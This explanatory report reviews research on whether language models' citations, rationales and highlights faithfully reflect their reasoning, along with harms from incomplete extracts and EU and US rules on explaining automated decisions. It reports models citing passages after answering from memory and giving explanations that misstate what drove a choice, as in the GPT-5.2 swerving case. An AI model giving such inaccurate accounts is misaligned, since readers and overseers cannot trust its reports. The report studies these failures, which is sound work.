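Many systems search a collection of documents, give the retrieved passages to a language model, and have it cite them in its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the passage both supports the statement and influenced it. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from its training and then finds a passage that seems to fit.

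Researchers tested Command R+, a model built for answering questions with citations, on real questions from people. They took a short phrase from an answer, usually two to four word-pieces, added it to a different passage, and asked the question again. If the model cites sources for their content, a stray phrase should not attract a citation. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

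Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the sources.

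For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets and in 2.9% on a dataset of web pages. In the control, the model cited none of these passages for the statement in question. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the studies used different models, chose the phrases differently, and counted different cases.

The control made a bigger difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On one dataset, the model cited all 69 such passages without any planting, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected them on that basis. After the planting it cited 58 of the 69, but only nine for the planted statement. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% is hard to interpret.

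Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B when it starts a citation. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. An early part of the network responded when the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. Changing the internal values at that name was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The values at the answer word mattered less, which suggests that the process that triggers a citation can run alongside the one that produces the answer instead of depending on it. The detailed analysis covered one model and very simple questions, but the result fits the Heath Ledger case, where the four added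 words matched the answer.

A citation that moves does not prove that the model answered from memory, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then attached the wrong citation. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains words from the answer, so citing it might count as following the instructions.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested directly whether a model's answer came from the passages or from its training. Suppose all the passages date an event to 1982. The researchers would change the year to 2010 throughout the passages and their titles, then ask the question again. A model that answers "2010" has used the passages, while one that still answers "1982" has relied on its training. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from training rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest,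 which has about 14 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 15.7%.

The rates depend on how false the new fact looks. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 4.6% when the year changed by two to five years, 8.2% when it changed by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when it changed by 120 to 200. An implausible year may make a model fall back on its training when it would normally have used the passage. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included the year from the passages, the year it had learned in training, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. The test had not allowed for this kind of answer.

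In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from training included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages, so having a citation did not show where an answer came from. Abbas and colleagues then tried software that judges whether a passage supports a statement, but it separated the two groups no better than chance. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from training will cite a passage that agrees with its answer.

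That argument holds in ordinary use, where the passage and the remembered fact usually match, so even a perfect checker would accept the citation. But it does not explain this experiment's result, because the altered passages gave a different year from the answer and a good checker should have rejected the citations. The result therefore also shows that the software was bad at comparing years.

A model may use its sources even when it already knows the answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original fact without any passages for 220 of the statements tested. When the passages contained an altered fact instead, it gave the altered fact in 191 of those cases.

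### Has the gap narrowed?

The citation studies from 2026 tested open models with no more than about 15 billion parameters, so they can't show whether today's strongest models cite more faithfully. The rise with size among the Qwen models suggests that larger models could do worse, since they have more facts from training, but Abbas and colleagues did not test this. Improving a model's answers does not seem to improve its citations automatically. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on web pages.

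There is better evidence on explanations that current models write in their own words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer versions have since replaced these three. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model says that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, for example, an observer should expect a different diagnosis for a patient of another age. Mayne and colleagues had other language models make such predictions with and without the explanation, then calculated

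gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence against the idea that models can only give reasons that would occur to any outsider.

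Explanations misled all five of the models making predictions in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and in 6% to 9% for the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

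The strongest models explain themselves better than very small ones do, but among the proprietary models there was no clear improvement with size. This result may not apply to quotations, because a few quoted words usually can't express a rule that an observer could apply to a new case. An explanation in the model's own words can state such a rule, for example "I would not swerve when the numbers are equal".

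Models can learn to report their own behaviour more accurately. Doi and colleagues trained the Tulu-2 models to name the word whose removal had the largest measured effect. After training, masking the words they named changed 30% of the smaller model's predictions on the sentiment task, up from 12%, and 26% of the larger model's, up from 14%. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested whether a Qwen model could predict if a hint in its input would change its answer. The hint changed the answer in about half of the cases, but without special training the model predicted a change in only 8.6%. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly uses a reward that favours explanations that mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision.

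## Where can an incomplete explanation do serious harm?

An incomplete extract is most dangerous when someone has to act on it quickly and is unlikely to open the source. In 2021, Google Search responded to a search about what to do after a seizure with a featured snippet, a box above the results with text that software has copied from a web page. The snippet listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth as things to do. The original page listed both as things not to do, but the software had left out the words that introduced the list.

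*First Aid for Seizures*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, warns that holding someone down during a seizure could injure either of you and that an object in the mouth can hurt the person's teeth or jaw. Screenshots show Google's error, but not whether anyone followed the advice. *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, a study of Google's automatic answers about common adult emergencies, noted that few researchers had studied how search engines answer first aid questions.

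The layout of a source affects how easily an extract can reverse its meaning. The CDC puts "Don't" at the start of every item, so anyone who copies one item also copies the warning. If the warning appears only in a heading above the list, an item copied on its own reads as an instruction to do what the source warns against.

### Patients, court cases, abusive posts and suicide risk

A rationale can leave out the same kind of word that a featured snippet does, although a snippet answers a question and a rationale explains a prediction. The texts in this table are made up.

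| Setting | Who reads the extract, and what they decide | Full text | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | A doctor or medical coder decides which illnesses to treat or record | Denies chest pain. Mother had breast cancer. Pneumonia in 2009. | chest pain … breast cancer … Pneumonia |
| Legal documents | A lawyer decides whether a case is worth bringing | The applicant argued that the search was unlawful. The court disagreed. | the search was unlawful |
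| Abusive posts | A moderator decides whether to remove a post | A man on the bus called me a parasite today. | parasite |
| Suicide risk | A crisis worker decides whether to contact someone, and how soon | Two years ago I wanted to die. I'm so glad I called my sister. | I wanted to die |

The three errors in the clinical row are old problems for medical software. In 2009 Henk Harkema, Wendy Chapman and colleagues published ConText, an algorithm that uses phrases such as "denies" and "history of" to mark nearby conditions as absent, past, or belonging to someone other than the patient. A selector can easily drop these phrases because they don't name an illness.

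CAML, a system that James Mullenbach and colleagues published in 2018, assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries and picks out a four-word phrase to explain each code. When they asked a physician to judge the phrases, they included a few words of context on either side. Those extra words would usually include a nearby "denies", but they would miss the heading "Family history" when an illness appears far down a long list under it, which is the same problem as in the seizure snippet. Neither project followed what happened to patients, so harm from such extracts is plausible but not documented. A wrong code could do lasting damage if it stays in the record and a later doctor takes it for a diagnosis.

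In legal documents, a longer extract may not be enough. In 2021, Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues published a dataset of about 11,000 European Court of Human Rights cases, in which models have to pick whole paragraphs as rationales. This keeps the grammar within each paragraph intact, but judgments often set out a view at length and reject it much later. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union about automated credit scoring, paragraph 24 gives an expert's opinion that the company had to disclose the mathematical formula behind a customer's score. In paragraph 59, the Court says that merely handing over a complex formula is not enough to meet the company's duty. Someone who saw only the item about the formula could mistake it for the ruling, and even someone who saw all of paragraph 24 would know that it was an expert's opinion but not what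 the Court decided.

The evidence of harm here comes from tests. When a legal expert read machine-made extracts from ten human rights cases without the rest of the case text, most of the extracts did not support the court's decision, but nobody's case depended on them.

The way researchers collect rationales for abusive posts makes it harder to learn which words show that a post is harmless. HateXplain, which Binny Mathew and colleagues published in 2021, contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the words behind their label only when they chose hateful or offensive. A selector trained on these marks gets many examples of words that count against a post, but none of words such as "called me", which show that the writer is quoting an insult.

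Classifiers also have trouble with such posts. HateCheck, a set of test sentences from Paul Röttger and colleagues (2021), includes posts that quote hate speech to condemn it and others that use a slur for the writer's own group in a friendly or defiant way. The models they tested often labelled these posts as hateful. If the rationale then shows a moderator only the slur, the wrong label seems correct.

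Ignoring this kind of context has caused documented harm. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, ruled on an Instagram post that explained how people were reclaiming Arabic insults for effeminate men. Meta had removed the post, restored it after an appeal, and removed it again after another user reported it. Before the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again, found that it did not break the rules, and restored it. The case shows that people lose legitimate posts when reviewers misjudge a slur, though it does not establish that showing reviewers only an extract caused the mistake.

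In suicide screening, an incomplete extract can make someone's risk look higher or lower than it is. A worker who sees only "I wanted to die" may send help to someone describing a past crisis. If the model rates a person as low risk, the extract may show "feeling calm today" but omit the sentence about giving away a dog, a possible warning sign. The second error is worse because the person may get no help.

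CLPsych, a workshop on language technology and clinical psychology, ran a contest on such extracts in 2024. The teams received posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, along with a risk level that experts had assigned to the author. They used language models to find phrases that supported this level, and the organisers compared these with phrases that experts had chosen. Like the evidence agents of Perez and colleagues, the teams had to support an answer they were given, but a working system would have to support its own estimate, even when that estimate is wrong. Nobody used the contest's results to make decisions about care, so they can't show whether such extracts help or harm.

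### How can someone dispute a reason they can't see?

People who receive a decision often want to challenge it. Jacovi and Goldberg list this as one of the main uses of highlights, and give legal settings as an example. They say a person can argue either that the model wrongly ignored words outside the rationale, or that the words in the rationale should have led to a different outcome.

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to read letters from loan applicants. One letter, from an address in a poor district, includes this sentence:

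> I missed two payments in March while I was in hospital, and I have paid on time ever since.

A bank refuses a loan and gives "missed two payments" as the rationale. The applicant could argue that the model ignored her hospital stay, but she can't tell whether it did, because words outside the rationale can affect the prediction, even in a select-then-predict model.

She could instead argue that two missed payments are too minor a reason to refuse a loan. If the address decided the prediction, she could win that argument and still be refused, because the missed payments didn't matter. If the employee who handles her complaint has an extract-only display, he sees only "missed two payments" and can't tell that there was a hospital stay to consider.

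Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a dispute seems easier to settle when the rationale is long enough to read like a summary, but that a select-then-predict model still can't guarantee that the rationale includes everything that informed the decision. Their own alternative, which predicts first and selects supporting words afterwards, guarantees only that the words support the decision. The applicant could see one piece of evidence against her, but she couldn't rule out that her address influenced the decision.

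Something similar happened to the customer in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, although her explanation was a score and some general information rather than words from a text. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the assessment worked, she was told that certain social and demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The information she received, including the score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court later saw clear signs that this information did not match the actual profiling. She could hardly dispute the reason for the refusal when the explanation pointed to the opposite result.

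### What does the law require of a short explanation?

Lawmakers want explanations to be short enough to understand and complete enough to use. EU and US rules balance these aims differently, and several of these rules changed in 2025 and 2026.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which the Court reasoned they can't do properly without first understanding the reasons for it.

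The explanation also has to be concise. The Court rejected both a complex formula alone and a detailed description of every step, because neither would be easy enough to understand. It suggested that telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. For the loan applicant, that could mean learning whether a different address would have got her the loan, which she cannot tell from "missed two payments".

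The judgment does not mention highlighted words, but a readable extract that leaves out the deciding factor would be hard to accept as an explanation of what the company actually did. The right to such an explanation remains in force after the EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help when a person makes the final decision after reading a model's output.

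Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of the cases where an incomplete explanation can do serious harm. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

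The article does not define "main elements". The phrase clearly allows an organisation to leave out minor details, but it is less clear whether "main elements" would include an input such as the troponin value, which decided only which other evidence counted. A rationale also can't satisfy the article by itself, because a few quoted words don't explain what part the system played in the decision.

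Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the ministry for social affairs. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, kept that as the general start date for the AI Act but postponed three sections on high-risk systems. For the kind of system that Article 86 covers, those sections apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it wasn't postponed. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, and the amendments leave unclear whether people can use Article 86 before those rules apply.

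If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the postponed date and doesn't significantly change its design afterwards, the Act generally doesn't apply to that system's operators. But systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comment on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

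Under the comments, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender has to give the real reason even when the applicant can't see how it relates to credit, as with "age of automobile". If an applicant passes an automatic scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons have to come from the employee's assessment. Listing the factors that lowered someone's credit score is not enough, because the lender may have refused the loan for another reason.

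The official rule does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This omission is much like leaving out a "not", because the applicant learns that length of residence mattered but not whether it was too short or too long.

Lenders can also choose how to pick the principal reasons. The comments describe two methods for scoring systems. Both look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below an average. One uses the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for passing, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Here is a made-up example with three factors:

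| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people at or just above the minimum | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 16 |

Compared with people who scored at or just above the minimum, the applicant is 5 points behind on payment history, 10 on the car and 8 on residence, so a notice with two reasons would list the car and the length of residence. Compared with all applicants, she is 20 points behind on payment history, 10 on the car and 6 on residence, so the notice would list payment history and the car. The scoring system and the decision are the same in both cases, but the choice of comparison determines whether she learns that payment history was her biggest weakness.

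The duty to give reasons remains, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on how the duty applies to algorithms. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on the proper use of sample forms, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The reasons must still be accurate, because the official comments also require this.

The CFPB then changed other parts of Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes provisions that supported claims of disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. In the withdrawn 2023 circular, the CFPB had described refusal notices as a way to prevent and identify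 discrimination, and this change could make an accurate notice less useful for that purpose. An applicant may still learn that her length of residence counted against her, but she may find it harder to challenge the lender for using a factor that disadvantages people of her background.

The changes are now in court. As Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reported, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on 29 October 2026. (The report is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.)

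Colorado will require banks to provide much more than a short list. From 1 January 2027, they must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This would help the applicant whose letter mentioned a hospital stay, because she could see that the bank's system had received her address. It would not tell her how much the address mattered, and a long list of data could make the deciding item harder to find.

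### Can showing more do harm too?

Restoring the context around an extract can reveal private information, sometimes about people who have nothing to do with the decision. Adding "Mother had" to a clinical extract that reads "breast cancer" corrects the impression that the patient had the disease, but it also discloses the mother's illness. A doctor has good reason to know about that illness, but someone who only checks a bill may not. In a court file, the sentences around an extract may include the name of a witness or a child.

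In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, the Austrian court's expert thought that the customer could check the company's explanation only if she also received a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after her own. Those scores would belong to other people, so the court asked whether a company could show such data only to an authority or a court, which would check the explanation on the customer's behalf. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes private proceedings as the solution where trade secrets prevent disclosure. This protects confidential information, but the customer has to rely on someone else to notice any errors in the explanation.

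The problem is more serious in suicide screening, because even a correct alert reveals something very personal. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that searched the tweets of people its users followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone", and alerted the user when it found one. The people who wrote the tweets did not have to agree to this. Samaritans suspended the app after just over a week because of privacy objections. More context would have helped users recognise a joke or a song lyric, but collecting more of each person's posts to provide it would have intruded further on their privacy.

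Longer explanations also take more time to read. Someone looking after a person having a seizure can't read a long medical article, and a moderator with a queue of reports can't study the history of every conversation. The Court of Justice and the CFPB both accept that too much detail can make an explanation less useful. Showing people more text doesn't guarantee that they will read the part that matters.

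Some omissions are easy to repair. The seizure snippet needed only the words "do not", which are quick to read and reveal nothing about anyone. For a patient whose record says "breast cancer", the missing word is "mother". Adding it would reveal a relative's diagnosis, so whoever designs the display has to decide which readers are entitled to see it.

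## Does it help to show the whole text with the chosen words highlighted?

Highlighting the chosen words in the full text lets readers see every word that an extract leaves out. A doctor who sees "Denies **chest pain**. Mother had **breast cancer**." can tell that the patient reports no chest pain and that the mother, not the patient, had cancer. A moderator who sees "A man on the bus called me a **parasite** today" can tell that the writer is reporting an insult. Readers also see counterevidence that the software did not highlight, such as the second sentence of "It **boils in two minutes**. The handle came off in the first week."

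Readers who see only an extract can't look for something they don't know is missing. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a spam filter, because you can't find a wrongly blocked email by looking in your inbox. The paper argues for interfaces that let readers notice the software's choices, judge them, and recover from the wrong ones.

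*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of software that detects harmful comments, includes examples where seeing the whole text helps. When the classifier wrongly labeled a comment toxic, a Shapley method sometimes gave most of the weight to a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. One such comment was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". The word "deplorable" looks like an insult on its own, but the full sentence shows that the writer is applying it to a group that includes the writer.

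However, showing the whole text doesn't change how the software chose the words, so it can't make a rationale faithful. If the shop's name decides the prediction for the kettle review but the display highlights "handle came off", the reader can see the name but can't tell that it mattered. The display may even mislead the reader further, because they could take the missing highlight as evidence that the model didn't use the name.

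### Do people read the unmarked words?

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested highlights on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. First, 108 people said whether they personally found the comments toxic, and 54 of them judged each comment. Then 480 others guessed what share of each comment's judges had called it toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more than three quarters. They earned five cents for each correct guess. Some saw only the comment, while others also saw red highlights, a model's prediction, or both.

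| What people saw with the comment | Correct guesses (%) | Guesses too low (%) | Guesses too high (%) | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4 | 27.6 | 17.9 | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4 | 35.3 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4 | 33.7 | 13.9 | 10.0 |

Highlights did not make people more accurate. Accuracy fell from 54.4% to 51.4%, which could be chance. But people who saw highlights without a prediction underestimated toxicity more often and overestimated it less often, and this change was statistically significant. When people already had the prediction, adding highlights made no significant difference to their mistakes but saved time. People with only the prediction took longer, presumably to reconcile it with their own opinion.

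Carton and colleagues presume that people concentrated on the highlighted words and neglected the rest, which sometimes contained toxic language. Another possible reason is that people could infer the model's prediction when a comment had no red, because the model marked little or nothing in the comments it considered harmless, which were about half of them. Highlights made people more likely to agree with the model when it predicted low toxicity and less likely to agree when it predicted high toxicity, so people questioned visible marks more than missing ones.

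The highlights came from a system built to avoid omissions. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced it, argues that a minimal explanation gives moderators "only a partial portrait" of why a comment is objectionable. An additional network searches the unmarked words for signs of an attack, and the selector is trained to mark whatever that network finds. Carton and colleagues compared these full highlights with a version that marked only the most toxic passage and another that marked single words from a fixed list. All three groups also saw the prediction, and they did about equally well. This was a weak test of fuller marking, since about half of the comments had few or no marks in any version.

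Carton and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that the model got wrong, so it was right only 37.5% of the time in the experiment, compared with 86% on ordinary comments. The participants were not trained moderators, and they saw each comment without the conversation around it.

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) describes older experiments which found that highlighting affects what people take from a text. In 1974, Fowler and Barker gave students documents that were already highlighted, and the students remembered the highlighted passages better than the rest. In 2009, Gier, Kreiner and Natz-Gonzalez found that highlighting irrelevant passages could impair comprehension. It also harmed metacognitive accuracy, or how well people judge their own understanding. A reader with badly chosen highlights may therefore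 understand less without realising it, much like the people in the school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues who had read only one side's arguments.

### How good do the marks have to be?

Ramírez and colleagues directly varied the quality of the highlighting in three tasks for online workers. In the first two, workers read summaries of scientific papers and decided whether a study included people over 60 (one task) or concerned technology for online social contact (the other). In the third, they decided whether an Amazon review was about a book.

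Other workers had already highlighted passages to justify their own answers. Two of the researchers rated each highlight as good, suboptimal, neutral or bad, where "bad" meant that it could lead someone to the wrong decision. They counted good and suboptimal highlights as useful. In the main experiment, 1,337 workers in six groups made 14,085 judgements. Four groups saw useful highlights in none, a third, two thirds or all of the texts, respectively. The fifth group saw no highlights, and the sixth saw several people's highlights combined.

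Putting useful highlights on every text did not significantly improve accuracy. The typical worker was right 67% of the time on the technology question and 94% of the time on the Amazon question, with or without highlights. On the age question, the typical worker's accuracy rose from 67% to 78%, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Bad highlights hurt workers' performance more than good highlights helped it. On the technology question, Ramírez and colleagues calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when workers accept the wrong papers or miss the right ones. The score was 0.72 without highlights and 0.73 to 0.74 for texts with good highlights. For texts with bad highlights, it was 0.55 in the group where two thirds of the texts had useful highlights, 0.18 where one third did, and 0.33 where none did. These comparisons are rough because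 the texts with bad highlights may have been harder to classify even without them.

The benefit of useful highlights was speed. For the Amazon reviews, the typical decision took 9.5 seconds when all the highlights were useful and 15.6 seconds without highlights. Ramírez and colleagues found the clearest time savings when at least two thirds of the texts had useful highlights. Workers who saw only useless highlights were faster than those whose highlights were useful a third of the time. Ramírez and colleagues think the first group learned to ignore the highlights. People can't follow such a simple rule when only some highlights are useful.

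A second experiment tested whether highlights would raise accuracy when the work was more tiring. In it, 255 workers answered the technology question for long summaries, and 83% of the texts had useful highlights. With six texts on each page, highlights cut the typical decision time from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, but accuracy again stayed at 67%. Highlights also made people more willing to do the job. Of the workers who received the version with highlights, 41% took it on, compared with 23% of those who received the version without them.

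In the third experiment, software chose the highlights, and only 18% to 62% of them were useful, depending on the software and the task. One program searched for a passage that answered the question and marked something even when there was no answer. In a paper unrelated to social technology, for example, it still highlighted the closest thing it could find. None of the three programs improved accuracy. They date from 2019 or earlier, and current models would probably choose better, but a display that always marks something can still make readers think there is evidence when there is none.

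Combining several people's highlights worked better. The display marked a word if at least a third of the people had marked it, which removed some of the eccentric choices, and it used a stronger colour when more people agreed. Across the three tasks, the gain in F1 score over showing no highlights was very small, about 0.01 to 0.015.

### Highlights can make a wrong answer more convincing

The workers in Ramírez and colleagues' study had to make their own decisions, but someone checking a chatbot's answer already has that answer on the screen, with highlights that seem to support it.

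The language model in the HoT system tags the key facts in a question and the same facts in its answer. Matching facts get the same colour, so a person can trace a number in the answer back to the question. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this helps people catch mistakes. They took 120 responses, half of them wrong, to school maths problems and reading comprehension questions. They also made a copy of each response with the same wording but no tags.

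The 63 participants were students, and each saw either only highlighted responses or only plain ones. They judged ten responses and had up to two minutes for each.

| What students saw | Average time (seconds) | Recognised right answers (%) | Recognised wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted response | 47.3 | 84.5 | 54.8 |
| Plain response | 62.4 | 78.8 | 72.2 |

Students with highlights showed more overreliance, accepting 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without them. Because students' scores varied widely, the evidence for this harm is stronger than for the benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, the increase in accepted wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, a measure of how much a difference typically varies by chance. The gain on right answers is only about 0.9 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

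Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve people's overall accuracy, because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If a model answered 1,000 questions and got 900 right, students with highlights would judge about 815 answers correctly, compared with 782 for students without them. But they would also accept 45 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 28, because the highlights made students worse at catching mistakes. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of checking, since someone who accepted every answer without looking would be right 900 times.

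The time limit doesn't fully explain the result. Students with highlights used only 47 of their 120 seconds on average, so many could have checked for longer. The highlights may have made the answers look already checked.

Accurate highlights could support a wrong answer. Take a made-up question: "A kettle holds 1.5 litres. How many 250 ml cups does it fill?" A model could highlight both numbers and repeat them correctly, but then divide wrongly and answer "five" instead of six. In the examples used to teach the models how to tag, Nguyen and colleagues marked the phrases needed to answer the question. A reader can learn from such marks which facts matter to the question, but not whether the model used them properly.

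The same prompting also made the models more accurate, by two to three percentage points on most groups of tasks. The models were from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but we can't tell from this experiment whether people would notice the mistakes that remain.

### A long word looks more important than a short one

Some displays use stronger colours for words with higher importance scores. Readers have to judge from the colours how much each word mattered, and they make systematic errors.

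In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences with words in different shades of red. They asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a particular word had been to the model. The shades were random, so the workers could judge a word's importance correctly only from its colour.

Colour had by far the strongest effect on the answers, but other features also changed them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may be due to the larger coloured area of longer words. Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, which suggests that people confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them.

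One participant gave a low rating to a full stop marked in red, and was "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". That doubt is sensible given how language works, but it can be wrong about a model, since Liu and colleagues found one that based its prediction on a single full stop. If a display had highlighted that full stop, many readers might have dismissed the highlighting as a mistake, even though it revealed the model's problem.

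People also judged colours relative to each other. One participant chose a rating by counting the darker shades in the sentence. A word can therefore seem less important beside a darker one, even when its own score is the same. Some participants treated a very pale colour as no colour at all.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. Word length and sentence length mattered again, and so did capital letters and a word's position in the sentence. In a third study, 60 people saw scores that a gradient method had produced for a real classifier. Of these misleading features, only word length had a significant effect in all three studies.

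Two changes to the display reduced the distortion. Using bar charts instead of coloured backgrounds removed the effect of word length. Correcting the shades in advance for people's likely over- or underestimation reduced the upward drift in ratings as participants saw more sentences. Neither change affects whether the scores are faithful, and readers could still misjudge the model even if every colour represented it accurately.

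Seeing which words mattered may not help people predict the model's behaviour either. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), participants practised editing texts to make a classifier less confident, some with highlights and some without. They then all did the same task without highlights. When the classifier was BERT, a neural network, participants who had practised with common kinds of highlights did no better than those who had seen none. Participants did better if their highlights had come from a much simpler model that imitated BERT and gave each word the same weight in every text. Fixed weights are probably easier to learn than scores that change with the context.

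### Would people do better with a written explanation?

Highlighting two phrases can't show how they are related. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) includes a fake product review that describes the same purchase as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. The written explanation points out this contradiction, while the highlighted version only colours individual words and leaves readers to find it themselves.

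Naveed and colleagues showed 166 people six reviews, each with both kinds of explanation for why the software classified it as fake or genuine. Comparing the two on a five-point scale, participants rated the written explanations as easier to understand, more satisfying, more trustworthy, more persuasive and more helpful for deciding.

These results are perceptions. Participants said which explanation "helped me make a better decision", but the study didn't measure whether their decisions were better. The language model that wrote the explanations had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study couldn't test whether the written explanations would have persuaded people to accept a wrong classification.

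The comparison also changed more than the format, because the highlights came from a separate classifier and the written explanations from ChatGPT. Naveed and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to give a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" based on the signs of fakery that people had mentioned in interviews, and they state that they were not trying to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. People may well prefer an explanation that matches their own way of thinking, but that makes it plausible without making it faithful. Answers to the different questions were also very closely correlated (0.99 between satisfaction and understanding), so participants may have been reporting the same general impression each time.

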